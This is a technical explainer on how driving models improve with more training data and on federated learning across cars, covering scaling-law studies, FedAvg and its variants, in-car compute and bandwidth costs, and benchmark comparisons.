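These forecasts are probably optimistic. When the team fitted its formulas to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for an accuracy that actually took 8,192. Improvement also varied by manoeuvre. Between 16 and 8,192 hours, the fitted error fell by about 42% for lane keeping and 30% for lane changes. Turns improved steadily for most of the range and then began to level off.

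The error floor is specific to this model and mix of data. The model received one camera image at a time, with no record of past movement, and predicted a single path. Some of the remaining error may be harmless, since good drivers don't all take the same path.

A larger model needed less data. The results above come from a network whose image encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers for the planner, had 11.2 million parameters. A model with a 24.3-million-parameter encoder matched the smaller model's 8,192-hour result after about 3,000 hours, 63% less data, and matched it on lane changes after 1,815 hours. Extra cameras helped less. Three cameras gave about the same overall error as one, though errors in lane changes and turns fell by 4% to 5% with 512 hours of data.

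The team's training schedule may also have reduced the measured benefit of more data. To save computation, the team passed the data through the model fewer times as the datasets grew, four times for 4,096 hours and twice for 8,192, so the last doubling of data came with no extra training computation.

### Four studies of closed-loop driving

All the numbers so far measure how well a model predicts a human driver's path. When Naumann and colleagues let their models drive in NVIDIA's simulator, extra data stopped helping at a much smaller training set. They used two highway scenarios with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in the lane, and measured how far each model drove before leaving the drivable area. The distance grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre, which takes 36 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. The model trained on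 8,192 hours drove no further than that, although it was much better at predicting paths.

The team tried making the training images look more like the simulator's and using larger planning networks, but neither changed the plateau. It attributes this partly to covariate shift and recommends DAgger, recovery paths that lead back to the lane centre, or closed-loop training.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) found a similar split with more data in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. The team, from Chinese research institutes and the carmaker Li Auto, collected about 30,000 hours of driving in 4 million short recordings. Its model used seven cameras and a lidar, and predicted six seconds ahead. Open-loop error followed a power law with an exponent of −0.188, so doubling the data cut the error by about 12%, and halving the error took 40 times as much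 data.

In closed loop, the models drove through 100 scenes the team had reconstructed from recordings and were scored on safety, comfort, rule-following, efficiency and navigation. With more training data, efficiency and navigation improved steadily. Safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then more slowly from somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings, or roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours. Rule-following rose unevenly. The team attributes this to imitation training, which never states the traffic rules, so the model has to infer them from what drivers do. It may pick up the wrong cue, such as setting off when the car in the next lane does instead of when the light turns green. Zheng and colleagues caution that their open-loop and closed-loop tests did not use fully matching conditions.

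Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found an even earlier plateau in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained an imitation model on Waymo's public motion data, which contains vehicle positions but no images. In simulation, the model's collision and off-road rates levelled off after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours of data.

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found that closed-loop driving kept improving as they scaled up training. They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven levels of computing. Each model received the previous five seconds and predicted the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. At each level, the team found the best balance between model size and number of training examples. With ten times the computing, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and used about 2.8 times as many examples.

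For the closed-loop test, the team briefly retrained each model to follow a route, then let it drive in 30-second simulated scenes chosen to be interesting and varied. Some simulated road users reacted to the car, while others replayed recorded movements. The number of failed scenes followed a power law, falling as computing increased.

| Study | Largest training set | What the model received | Closed-loop result |
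|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | about 200 hours | Vehicle positions, map | Levels off near 50 hours |
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Camera images, speed, route command | Levels off at 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | about 30,000 hours | Cameras and lidar, route | Safety gains slow after about 1,500 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Positions of road users, map, traffic lights | Failures keep falling as model, data and computing grow together |

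### Why the results disagree

Earlier studies found that open-loop gains did not carry over to closed-loop driving. Waymo's team points out that those studies compared models with different architectures, sizes and training goals, any of which could have distorted the results, while Waymo varied only scale. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature, but it doesn't explain NVIDIA's plateau, because Naumann and colleagues also kept their architecture fixed as the data grew.

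A more important difference is that NVIDIA added data to a model of a given size, while Waymo increased model size, data and computing together. Waymo's result therefore shows that scaling all three improves driving, but not how much of the gain came from data. NVIDIA's result with the larger encoder suggests that a good part of it could have come from other factors.

NVIDIA and Waymo also used different tests. NVIDIA measured how far a car went before leaving the road. Waymo counted a scene as a failure if the car caused a collision, made much more progress than the human driver had, or made much less. The last two conditions measure how closely the model imitates the recorded driver, which is also what open-loop tests measure. This makes agreement between Waymo's test and open-loop tests less surprising.

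Waymo's planner could also detect and correct its errors more easily. It sampled 128 possible paths, picked one close to the others, drove along it for a tenth of a second and then planned again. NVIDIA's model produced a single path from images, and its simulator's images differed from the real ones used in training. That visual difference cannot be the only cause, because the models in the study by Jeon and colleagues received positions instead of images and their performance still levelled off early.

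The studies also disagree less than they seem to. Waymo's closed-loop formula includes a floor too, and its team suspects that the floors in its results come from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and short list of inputs. All four curves flatten, some sooner than others, and those that flattened early came from models that were small, had little data, or both. Training a Waymo-style model of fixed size on growing amounts of data and counting only collisions could settle the matter, but none of the four studies did this.

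*DriveVLA-W0* (2025), a paper on driving models that also learn to predict how a scene will develop, says the NVIDIA study found steady gains in both closed loop and open loop. NVIDIA's paper reports no such gains beyond 256 hours.

### Adding the right data

Extra data can help far more when developers choose it. Zheng and colleagues sorted their recordings into 23 kinds of scenario and picked two on which their model did badly. They then replaced some of the 2 million training recordings with an equal number of additional recordings of those two kinds.

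One scenario was a lane change on the way to a side road. Raising the number of examples from 4,972 to 7,218 cut the average error from 0.788 to 0.711 metres, and raising it to 21,836 cut the error to 0.529 metres, a third less than at the start. The other scenario, joining a main highway from a side road, began with only 643 examples. The error fell by 17% with 1,485 examples and by about a quarter with 2,569.

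The targeted approach cut the error in the lane-change scenario by a third with fewer than 17,000 extra recordings. If the team's general formula applied to that scenario, the same improvement would take about eight times as much data of every kind, or some 15 million extra recordings.

The comparison is rough. The experiment measured only open-loop error, and it covered two scenarios that the team chose because the model did badly on them, so part of the gain could be chance. The team could add examples because Li Auto's dataset already contained thousands of these manoeuvres, but a developer with too few recordings of overturned trailers cannot simply add more.

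Models can sometimes handle a scenario that was absent from their training by combining others. Zheng and colleagues removed two of the 23 scenario types from the training data and tested models on them. One was steering around an obstacle at highway speed. The training data still included highway driving and cars steering around obstacles at low speed, but not the combination. The model trained on 50,000 recordings did worse on the missing scenarios than on similar ones in its training data. With 2 million recordings, the gap almost closed, and the error on highway obstacles was lower than on some familiar scenarios. This is encouraging for unrecorded situations made up of familiar parts, but less so for an object or rule with no counterpart in the data.

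Cars may also be able to learn from other people's driving. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the trajectories of road users that Waymo's cars had observed, then tested them on the cars' own driving. Ten observed miles were about as useful as two or three miles driven by Waymo's staff. Since a car observes many others on each trip, this could multiply the useful data. However, all the observations came from the same type of car with the same sensors, so recordings from mixed fleets may be less useful.

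### Model size, training, sensors and reasoning

The evidence that hours of driving alone are the main shortage is fairly weak. In NVIDIA's study, a larger model reached the same accuracy with 63% less data. However, Waymo found that the best driving model for a given amount of computing was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it needed far more examples for its size. Its team suspects that driving data is repetitive, so a model has to process a lot of it to find the less common manoeuvres. That explanation also suggests that the shortage is more in the mix of data than in the quantity.

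*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* found that the amount of recorded driving was not yet the limit for a different kind of model, one that generates driving video. The study covered more than 200 such models, with up to 1.1 billion parameters, and a formula fitted to the results predicted the error of a model eight times larger than any in the fit to within 3.6%. Training repeatedly on the same recordings worked as well as training on new ones. The proposed explanation is that the training method adds new random noise to each clip on every pass, so the model never gets exactly the same exercise twice. The finding may not hold for a model that copies recorded drivers, because its labels are fixed and, unlike a video generator, it has to steer.

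Some researchers think imitation labels carry too little information. In the NVIDIA study, each label was a path of 15 points, or 30 numbers, while each camera image had nearly 200,000 pixels. *DriveVLA-W0* argues that training a model to predict future images as well as actions changes the scaling law, because the model then has much more to learn from in every recording.

Others change how the model practises. *Lao Siji* (2026) started from openpilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but cannot turn at junctions. Before closed-loop training, openpilot failed by steering wrongly 2.5 to 3.8 times as often as by hitting something in front, so the researchers used the training to correct only its steering. They report that good scores on open-loop benchmarks are only weakly related to closed-loop driving, and that their attempts to improve the model through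 data selection and longer training failed. Jeon and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, with a model that started from the same recorded scenes but practised in simulation. With at most 10,000 scenes (25 hours of recordings), it had far fewer collisions and departures from the road than the imitation model had with up to eight times as many scenes. This kind of practice needs few recordings, but it needs a good simulator.

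Tesla's crashes are the strongest evidence that sensors can cause these failures. If glare hides the car ahead, neither a larger model nor more hours of driving data will reveal it. The car needs another type of sensor or a system that slows down when visibility is poor. NVIDIA's small gain from extra cameras is weak evidence about sensor limits, because the side cameras recorded the same weather as the front one.

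Poor reasoning is harder to measure, because a model can score well for the wrong reasons. Jeon and colleagues tested this by randomly removing other vehicles from simulated scenes. The models drove worse, even when theirs was the only car left, although less traffic should make driving easier. They had apparently learned to rely on other vehicles as a cue for how to drive.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal numbers to predict where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. If the classifier succeeds, those numbers contain that information in some form. More training data helped the models ignore distant vehicles and improved their predictions in simple cases such as driving straight, but it helped much less with turns. In near-collisions, the dangerous vehicle showed up in the models' internal predictions too late to be of use.

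When the researchers corrected those internal predictions by hand, the planned paths became safer. The models could therefore avoid a collision once they had the right prediction, but they did not predict the danger early enough on their own. The imitation model's average accuracy on these predictions stopped rising at about 10,000 scenes. Most of the scenes added after that showed ordinary traffic, in which no vehicle posed a threat.

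## How do cars train a shared model without handing over their data, and what does it cost?

The standard method of federated learning is simple, but it works less well when the cars have recorded very different driving, which is when sharing would be most useful. Training also happens in the car instead of a data centre, so the car has to supply memory, electricity and connection time. But the car sends far less data than if it uploaded everything its sensors recorded, though not necessarily less than if it uploaded a few chosen clips.

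### One round of FedAvg

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and proposed its standard method, FedAvg (federated averaging). In each round, the server chooses some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, whose parameters are $w_t$. Client *k* trains it on $n_k$ examples, in one or more passes, and returns the parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. If the chosen clients hold *n* examples between them, the server's weighted average is

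$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Suppose the model has only one parameter, *w*, the gap in seconds it leaves to the car ahead. It learns the gap by copying drivers. Three cars take part, and *w* is currently 1. Each car takes one training step, which moves *w* halfway toward the gap its own driver keeps.

| Car | Recordings | Driver's gap | *w* after training | Share of data | Share × *w* |
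|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 600 | 1.5 s | 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Motorway | 300 | 2 s | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Snow | 100 | 4 s | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The last column adds up to 1.45, the new value of *w*. The next round brings it to 1.675, and after many rounds it settles at 1.9, the same value that ordinary training on all 1,000 recordings in one place would give. This value is poor for the car in the snow, whose driver keeps more than twice that distance, because a model with one parameter can't learn separate gaps for dry roads and snow. A larger model could, provided the snow recordings had enough influence on it.

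FedAvg was designed for phones, where sending data is slow and computing takes almost no time by comparison, so McMahan and colleagues had each client do a lot of training between rounds. In one test, 100 simulated clients each held 600 images of handwritten digits, and ten clients trained in each round. The model took 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when each client calculated a single gradient per round, and 20 rounds when each client made five passes over its images in batches of ten.

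All clients have to start a round from the same parameters. In one experiment, averaging two digit-recognition models trained from different random starting points produced a bad model. When the two models shared a starting point, their average was better than either model alone. Averaging probably fails with different starting points because two networks can store the same skill in different parameters, so their average mixes unrelated numbers.

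### Client drift

Data from different cars is usually non-IID, meaning its make-up differs from car to car. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui (2024), in *FedPylot*, list three differences that matter for driving. The same kind of object can look different, as a pedestrian does in summer and in snow. Some objects are common for one car and absent for another. Some cars record much more data than others.

During local training, each copy of the model moves toward the parameters that suit its own recordings. Researchers call this client drift, and averaging doesn't always cancel it. Suppose that two cars with equal amounts of data train the following-distance model, but measure the error in metres instead of seconds. The motorway car travels at 30 metres per second and its driver keeps a gap of 2 seconds. The city car travels at 10 metres per second with a gap of 1 second. The same error in *w* costs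 three times as many metres on the motorway, or nine times as much after squaring. Leaving out a constant factor, the two errors to minimise are

$$F_{\text{motorway}}(w) = \tfrac{9}{2}(w-2)^2, \qquad F_{\text{city}}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$$

Training on the pooled data gives *w* = 1.9. FedAvg also reaches 1.9 if each car takes one small step per round. But if each car trains until it can improve no further, the motorway car returns 2, the city car returns 1, and the average is 1.5. More rounds don't help, because each one starts and ends at 1.5. Long local training reduces communication but causes this drift.

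Drift slowed training in the digit test. With 20 passes per round, the model took 18 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when the images were shuffled among the clients, and 173 when most clients had only two of the ten digits. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) found that the more skewed the clients' data was, the further the trained parameters ended up from those of ordinary training. But McMahan and colleagues also found that non-IID data helped a model learn to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The model took 41 rounds when each client held one role's lines and 192 when the lines were shuffled. The researchers guess that a few roles had enough lines to make long local training worthwhile.

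Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed a remedy called FedProx. Each client minimises its own error plus a penalty for moving away from the parameters that the server sent:

$$h_k(w) = F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

The constant μ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-car example, FedProx settles at 1.64 with μ = 1 and at 1.83 with μ = 9, compared with 1.5 for FedAvg and a correct answer of 1.9. But the stronger penalty slows training. Each round closes 70% of the remaining distance to the final value with μ = 1 and only 30% with μ = 9.

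On highly varied data, FedProx improved accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points over FedAvg in the paper's tests. Part of that gain came because FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, while FedAvg discards it. Tests on driving tasks showed much less benefit. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Cherukuri, Sha and Huang, 2025) measured an improvement of less than one percentage point in object detection, and local training on one client took 15% to 18% longer. In simulated driving, *FedE2E* (Lian and López, 2026) found that FedProx's score was less than half of FedAvg's after five rounds.

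Another method, *SCAFFOLD* (2019), gives each client a correction that estimates how its own gradient differs from the average one. The client applies the correction at every local step, so it can train for longer without drifting toward its own optimum. But it has to store the correction between rounds, which is easy for a company and awkward for a private car that may take part once and not again for months.

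The server can also steady training by itself. Quéméneur and Cherkaoui's system uses server momentum, in which the server adds a share of its previous changes to each new one. A round with an unusual mix of cars then has less effect on the model's direction.

### Separate statistics and personalised models

Some parameters are better left out of the average. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract the mean from their inputs and divide by the spread. Suppose that image brightness has a mean of 180 and a spread of 30 for a car in the snow, and a mean of 60 and a spread of 20 for a car that drives mostly at night. Averaging these statistics gives a mean of 120 and a spread of 25. A typical snow image then comes out at (180 − 120)/25 = 2.4 and a typical night image at −2.4, when both should be zero, so the next layer receives numbers unlike those it learned from.

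*FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps all the batch normalisation parameters on each client and averages the rest. It gives motorway and city driving as an example of the differences in clients' data that this handles. The method adds no network traffic and hardly any computing. A car that joins after training can estimate its own batch normalisation statistics by running some of its unlabelled images through the model.

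A personalised model can go beyond separate statistics and give each car or region its own final layers, while sharing the rest of the network. This helps when two regions need different answers to the same image, such as whether to turn right at a red light. In *FLAD*, Xiang, Zhi and colleagues (2025) trained a vision model across simulated towns, and its accuracy on traffic lights rose from 79.9% to 92.7%. They credit personalisation to particular towns, but the model also received additional training, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. With personalised models, a car that crosses a border needs another region's version, and its maker has to test many models instead of one.

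### Who takes part, and what they exchange

Researchers have proposed several ways to organise the training, which differ in who trains and what travels.

| Arrangement | Who trains | What travels |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-device | Individual cars | Parameters, between a changing sample of cars and a server |
| Cross-silo | A few companies or national data centres | Parameters, between all of them and a server |
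| Hierarchical | Cars grouped by area | Parameters to a roadside or regional server, then one average per area to a central server |
| Cyclic weight transfer | Usually a few organisations | One model, from each client to the next |
| One-shot with knowledge distillation | A few organisations | Each client's finished model, once |

According to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), training between organizations such as companies (cross-silo) can have as few as two clients and more often has dozens or hundreds, while training across devices such as cars (cross-device) can have millions. Companies have powerful computers and permanent connections, so they can exchange large models and store corrections between rounds. Cars connect and disconnect, and *Scalable federated machine learning with FEDn* (2021) identifies communication and failed connections as the main difficulties of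 the cross-device setting.

Cross-silo training helps companies that can't pool their archives because of competition or data-transfer laws, but each company still has to collect the recordings from its cars in the usual way. Only cross-device and hierarchical training can use recordings that are still in the cars.

A hierarchical arrangement mainly reduces long-distance traffic. If 1,000 cars each send a 200 MB model to a regional server, that server receives 200 GB but passes on only 200 MB. Averaging by region and then across regions gives exactly the same result as averaging all the cars at once, as long as every average is weighted by the amount of data used in training. But if the regional servers run several rounds of their own before combining their models, the regional models can drift apart, just as the models of individual cars do.

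In cyclic weight transfer, the model trains on one client and is then sent to the next, with no averaging. The drawback is that the last client has the most influence. In the two-car example, a model that trains fully on each car ends at 1 if the city car is last and at 2 if the motorway car is last. Training for less time on each client and repeating the circuit reduces this effect. *Communication-Efficient Diffusion Strategy for Performance Improvement of Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2022) combines cyclic transfer with averaging. Several models are passed between mobile devices before the server averages them, and each model is sent next to the device whose data would best balance the data it has already trained on.

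One-shot federated learning suits organisations that would hand over a finished model but not join in round after round. Simple averaging works badly here, because the models have trained separately for a long time. Lian and López instead use knowledge distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs or internal features of others (the teachers). In their main test, three clients each trained a driving model on recordings from a different simulated town, and the server held labelled recordings from a fourth. The server combined the three models as follows:

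- It recalculated each teacher's batch normalisation statistics on its own images.
- It rotated each teacher's internal features to match the student's as closely as possible, since separately trained networks can represent the same road in different coordinates.
- It mixed the teachers' features, giving more weight to those that agreed with the others. Half of the total weight was always shared equally, so each of the three teachers kept at least a sixth.
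- It trained the student to reproduce the mixture and also to predict the recorded steering and pedal use.

The student scored 56 out of 100 in simulated driving, compared with 7 for one round of FedAvg and 59 for five rounds. So distillation can replace most of the rounds, but only if the server has suitable data of its own. Weighting teachers by agreement is also questionable for rare events, because the only teacher that has learned about reindeer will differ from the others for a good reason.

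Cars can also use distillation. In *FedADAS* (Mujtaba, Radchenko and colleagues, 2026), up to 115 simulated clients learned to recognise a yawning driver. Each client ran its model on a common set of images and sent only the outputs, which the server averaged and returned as training targets. This cut traffic by a factor of up to 9,974 compared with sending parameters. The saving would be smaller for a planner or an object detector, whose outputs contain much more than a yes or no. The paper mentions open datasets and test drives as sources of the common images, but in its published algorithm each car contributes samples of its own recordings, so cars still hand over some of their data.

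Cars that exchange outputs can run different networks. This is useful because FedAvg can't average models of different shapes, and a carmaker's older vehicles often have weaker computers than its new ones. In Sweden, RISE's 24-month *DREAM* project, whose partners include the driving-software company Zenseact, is studying distillation as a way to transfer what a model has learned when the vehicle platform changes. The project still needs some pooled data, so it will also collect recordings from a fleet of cars and share them among the partners.

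### Storage and memory

Cherukuri and colleagues report that an autonomous vehicle can produce 20 to 40 TB of sensor data a day. They also mention a rate of one gigabyte per second, at which producing that much data would take six to eleven hours of driving. Those hours fit a robotaxi better than a private car. A private car with the same sensors, driven an hour a day, would produce 3.6 TB. Either vehicle would fill a 1 TB drive in about 17 minutes of driving.

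The car therefore has to choose which moments to keep and compress the video. Thirty seconds from eight cameras, at 5 Mbit/s each, takes up 150 MB, so the same drive could hold about 6,700 clips.

Memory is a tighter limit. According to Xiang and colleagues, older perception models need about 2 GB, while those built on transformers, networks that compare every part of the input with every other part, need over 16 GB. A vehicle can have less than 12 GB available. Training a model takes much more memory than using it to drive, because the computer must store intermediate results, gradients and the optimiser's running records. Xiang and colleagues estimate the total at about ten times the size of the model.

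That rule can greatly underestimate the memory needed for high-resolution images. Cherukuri and colleagues trained a detector on images 960 pixels wide. Its 68 million parameters would take up 136 MB at two bytes each, but training used about 28 GB of memory with 16 images at a time and 8.7 GB with four. The smaller batch would fit in a car with 12 GB of spare memory, but accuracy on the more varied of the two datasets fell from 65.7% to 62.9%.

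A car can save memory by training only a small part of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the existing parameters and adds a small correction to some of the network's large matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, which has a million parameters, the correction might be the product of a 1,000 by 4 matrix and a 4 by 1,000 matrix, which together have 8,000 parameters, or 0.8% of the original. The car trains and sends only these smaller matrices. *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* (Borazjani, Nadimi and colleagues, 2026) describes similar methods that insert small trainable layers or add trainable numbers to the input.

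Xiang and colleagues give the trainable share as 0.1% to 1%. This removes most of the memory needed for gradients and optimiser records, but the car must still hold and run the whole model. A language model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, which is already more than the 12 GB. FLAD therefore keeps its language model on a regional server, and the cars train only the part that interprets camera and lidar data. While driving, each car sends the features it has extracted to that server and receives a path to follow. A dropped connection could therefore interrupt the driving as well as the training.

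FLAD also splits the vision model among nearby cars whose computers are too small to train it alone. Each car holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next, and the cars take turns going first so that all of their recordings contribute. In a test on three of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers, average memory use was 3.1 GB, and training ran at 75% of the speed of a single machine with enough memory. Splitting the model increases local traffic. In a test with two boards, each handled about 2.4 GB of data in under 15 minutes, or 12 times the size of a 200 MB model.

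### Electricity, parking and dropped connections

Electricity is a minor cost. Cherukuri and colleagues measured 250 to 375 watts during training on a data-centre processor. Ten rounds with a mid-sized detector took one client about 16 minutes, which works out to roughly a tenth of a kilowatt-hour. A car's computer draws less power but takes much longer. Mujtaba and colleagues found that one pass over the training images on a Jetson AGX Orin took 308 minutes with a large detector and 41 minutes with a small one. If the board drew 50 watts, the longer run would use about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, enough to drive an electric car a kilometre or two.

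Finding time to train is harder. McMahan and colleagues planned for phones to train only while charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi. Borazjani and colleagues point out that the equivalent for cars is an electric car parked at a charger with its computer idle. A moving car needs that computer for driving, and its connection switches between base stations. Overnight charging would leave time for the five-hour run, but the same detector took 13 hours on the weaker Jetson Nano.

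These conditions also affect whose driving the model learns from. Cars with a home charger and good Wi-Fi would take part often, while taxis and cars parked on the street would take part less. If the street-parked cars do more of their driving in dense old city centres, the model will learn less about those places. FedAvg's random choice of clients can't correct this, because the server can only choose among the available cars.

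Some cars will drop out after they have started training. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that a device can become ineligible when it no longer meets the battery, network or idleness conditions. The effect on the model depends on what the missing cars had recorded. In Cherukuri and colleagues' test with eight clients, accuracy was close to 60% when any one client was missing. It fell to 47.8% without the two largest clients, whose data contained three-quarters of the labelled cars. Each missing car would matter less in a fleet of millions, unless it had the only recording of a particular situation.

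Splitting a model among cars makes dropouts more disruptive because each group needs all its members. If each of five cars has a 95% chance of staying connected, the group has a 77% chance of staying complete. FLAD prepares replacement plans in advance, and its test system recovered from a lost device in 5 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for a full restart. The tests ran on a few boards rather than a fleet in traffic.

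### Traffic, and what to compare it with

A model with 100 million parameters at two bytes each is 200 MB. A car that takes part in 100 rounds downloads and uploads it 100 times, so the traffic is

$$100 \times 2 \times 200\ \text{MB} = 40\ \text{GB}$$

The 40 GB is only 0.1% to 0.2% of the 20 to 40 TB of raw sensor data that an autonomous vehicle may record in a day. At 4 Mbit/s, the rate Cherukuri and colleagues give for one vehicle on a fast type of 5G, sending the 40 GB would take 22 hours, and sending a day's raw data would take more than a year.

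Carmakers don't need to collect everything, and event-triggered upload is the realistic alternative: the car sends its maker a short recording only when a preset condition is met. The 40 GB of federated traffic equals about 270 of the 150 MB clips described above, or five years of uploads at one clip a week. The federated car's uploads, which are usually slower than downloads, account for 20 GB of that, or about 130 clips. The maker can also use an uploaded clip to train every later model, while federated training needs new rounds and new traffic for each model.

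The saving depends on the alternative and on how much of the model the cars exchange. If they train and send only 1% of the parameters, the traffic for 100 rounds falls to 400 MB plus one download of the full model, which is less than the size of five clips.

The server can also reduce traffic by asking fewer cars to take part. Suppose it chooses 1,000 cars at random from a fleet of a million in each of the 100 rounds and exchanges the full model with them. The traffic averages 40 MB per car, or 40 TB for the fleet, compared with 40,000 TB if every car took part in every round. The 40 TB would be enough to send about 270,000 clips. But fewer than one car in ten would ever take part, and the recordings in the rest would have no effect on the model.

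## How well do federated driving models perform?

In the most complete test so far, federated driving models beat models trained on a single client's data and did almost as well as one trained on all the data in one place. Most tests are small simulations that use recordings already collected and labelled centrally. The best-documented system in regular use, NVIDIA's, connects data centres in different countries and does not train in cars.

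### Two baselines

A federated model's score is hard to interpret without two other scores. One comes from a model that learned only from a single client's data, which is what that client would have without taking part. The other comes from a model that learned from all the clients' data pooled in one place. Pooling is normally the upper limit for a given set of recordings, because nothing is lost in averaging. If *A* is the score of the best single client, *P* the pooled score and *F* the federated score, the share of the possible gain that federation captures is

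$$\frac{F - A}{P - A}$$

Suppose one carmaker's own detector finds 60% of cyclists, a detector trained on three carmakers' pooled recordings finds 80%, and a federated detector finds 75%. Federation then captures 15 of the 20 percentage points gained by pooling, a ratio of 0.75. A ratio above 1 means that the federated model beat the pooled one, which is a reason to check whether both had the same amount of training.

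### Driving through simulated towns

Lian and López published the fullest comparison in November 2026. They used recordings from four towns in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each training example has a front and a rear camera image, the car's speed and a route command as inputs, and the recorded driver's steering, throttle and brake as targets. All the models share a fairly small network design that takes each image at 400 by 225 pixels and outputs steering and acceleration.

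In the closed-loop test, each model drove the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car covers, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction, such as a collision. A car that covers 80% of a route with a penalty factor of 0.6 scores 48. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes it in time and without infractions.

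| Model | Training examples | Driving score | Successful routes | Average share of route covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town15 alone | 72,459 | 29.8 | 4% | 52% |
| Town03 alone | 81,276 | 41.9 | 15% | 58% |
| Town12 alone | 94,111 | 46.9 | 14% | 69% |
| Town13 alone | 125,655 | 50.0 | 19% | 70% |
| FedAvg, one round | 373,501 | 7.1 | 0% | 8% |
| FedE2E, one exchange | 373,501 | 55.9 | 25% | 72% |
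| FedAvg, five rounds | 373,501 | 58.5 | 25% | 78% |
| FedE2E, five rounds | 373,501 | 60.4 | 27% | 80% |
| All data pooled | 373,501 | 63.3 | 29% | 80% |

Lian and López's distillation method, FedE2E, captured 44% of the possible gain in driving score after one exchange and 78% after five rounds. FedAvg captured 64% after five rounds.

After a single round, FedAvg's averaged model could barely drive. The car covered 8% of the average route, and it had the best infraction record of all the models because it hardly moved. The score recovered in later rounds, when every client started from the same averaged model.

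After five rounds, FedE2E scored only 1.8 points higher than FedAvg, an older and simpler method whose score had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across the three seeds. Lian and López also used FedAvg for every FedE2E round after the first, and FedE2E's score rose unevenly, from 55.9 to 56.8, 59.6, 58.3 and 60.4.

In the main one-exchange test, the server's own labelled data came from Town12. A model trained on that town alone scored 46.9, and using the three clients' models raised the score by 9 points. When Lian and López gave the server data from a different town, the score ranged from 54.0 to 57.5. Most of the gain over the best single client came from rotating the clients' internal features to match the server's model. Without that step, the score fell to 50.8.

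The single-client scores rise with the amount of data from each town. The pooled model's advantage may therefore come partly from having three times as many examples as the best single client, and not only from having seen four towns. The study does not include a model trained on 373,501 examples from one town, which would separate the two effects.

It is also unclear whether the models had trained on some of the test streets. Lian and López describe their training and testing maps as different, but they don't list the towns of the 220 test routes, and the training recordings come from the same benchmark. If some routes run through the four training towns, the scores partly measure driving on familiar streets, and the pooled and federated models had an extra advantage over the single-client models, each trained on only one town.

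None of these models drives well. The pooled model succeeded on about 64 of the 220 routes, and FedE2E succeeded on about 59 after five rounds. Models this weak probably make many mistakes unrelated to where their data came from, so the gap between federated and pooled training could be wider or narrower for better models.

The benchmark also sorts the routes by driving skill. On emergency braking, the best single client succeeded on 21% of routes, FedE2E after one exchange on 28% and the pooled model on 33%. The order was reversed on giving way, where the model trained only on Town03 succeeded on 63% of routes, FedE2E on 47% and the pooled model on 37%. Data from the other towns may have diluted what the models learned from Town03, but the percentages are consistent with only ten give-way routes per run, in which case fewer than three routes separate the best and worst results.

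### Detecting objects

Federated training appears to beat pooled training on object detection. Cherukuri and colleagues divided three public datasets among simulated cars and trained several versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The table gives the results for YOLOv8, the most accurate of these versions.

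| Dataset | Clients | Pooled | FedAvg | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 4 | 81.6% | 87.5% | 82.0% |
| BDD100K | 8 | 61.4% | 61.5% | 45.7% |
| nuScenes | 4 | 56.3% | 60.6% | 41.8% |

The federated models probably led because they trained for longer. They made 30 passes through the data, in ten rounds of three local passes, while the pooled models made 10. The study's test of Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, has the same imbalance. The detector scored 68.1% on KITTI after 50 pooled passes and 74.7% after 90 federated passes, in 30 rounds of three. The study therefore supports the claim that federated detectors can learn well, but it doesn't show that federation improves on pooling. Cherukuri and colleagues also had no time to repeat runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point, such as those between FedAvg and FedProx, could be chance.

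The researchers set out to give each client a different mixture of objects, but their published counts show that the clients differed mainly in how many objects they had. On BDD100K, a large American set of dashcam images, the largest client had about 644,000 labelled objects and the smallest about 9,800, but cars made up 55% of the objects for both and pedestrians 7%. The mixtures seen by real cars in Norway and Arizona would differ much more, so client drift would be a bigger problem.

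The last column of the table is more relevant to private cars, which connect at different times. In asynchronous training, the server updates the shared model whenever a client reports, without waiting for the others. On BDD100K, this scored about 16 points lower than FedAvg. Cherukuri and colleagues attribute the gap to the faster clients, whose data dominated the shared model. They limited the experiment to ten updates, so longer training might have narrowed it.

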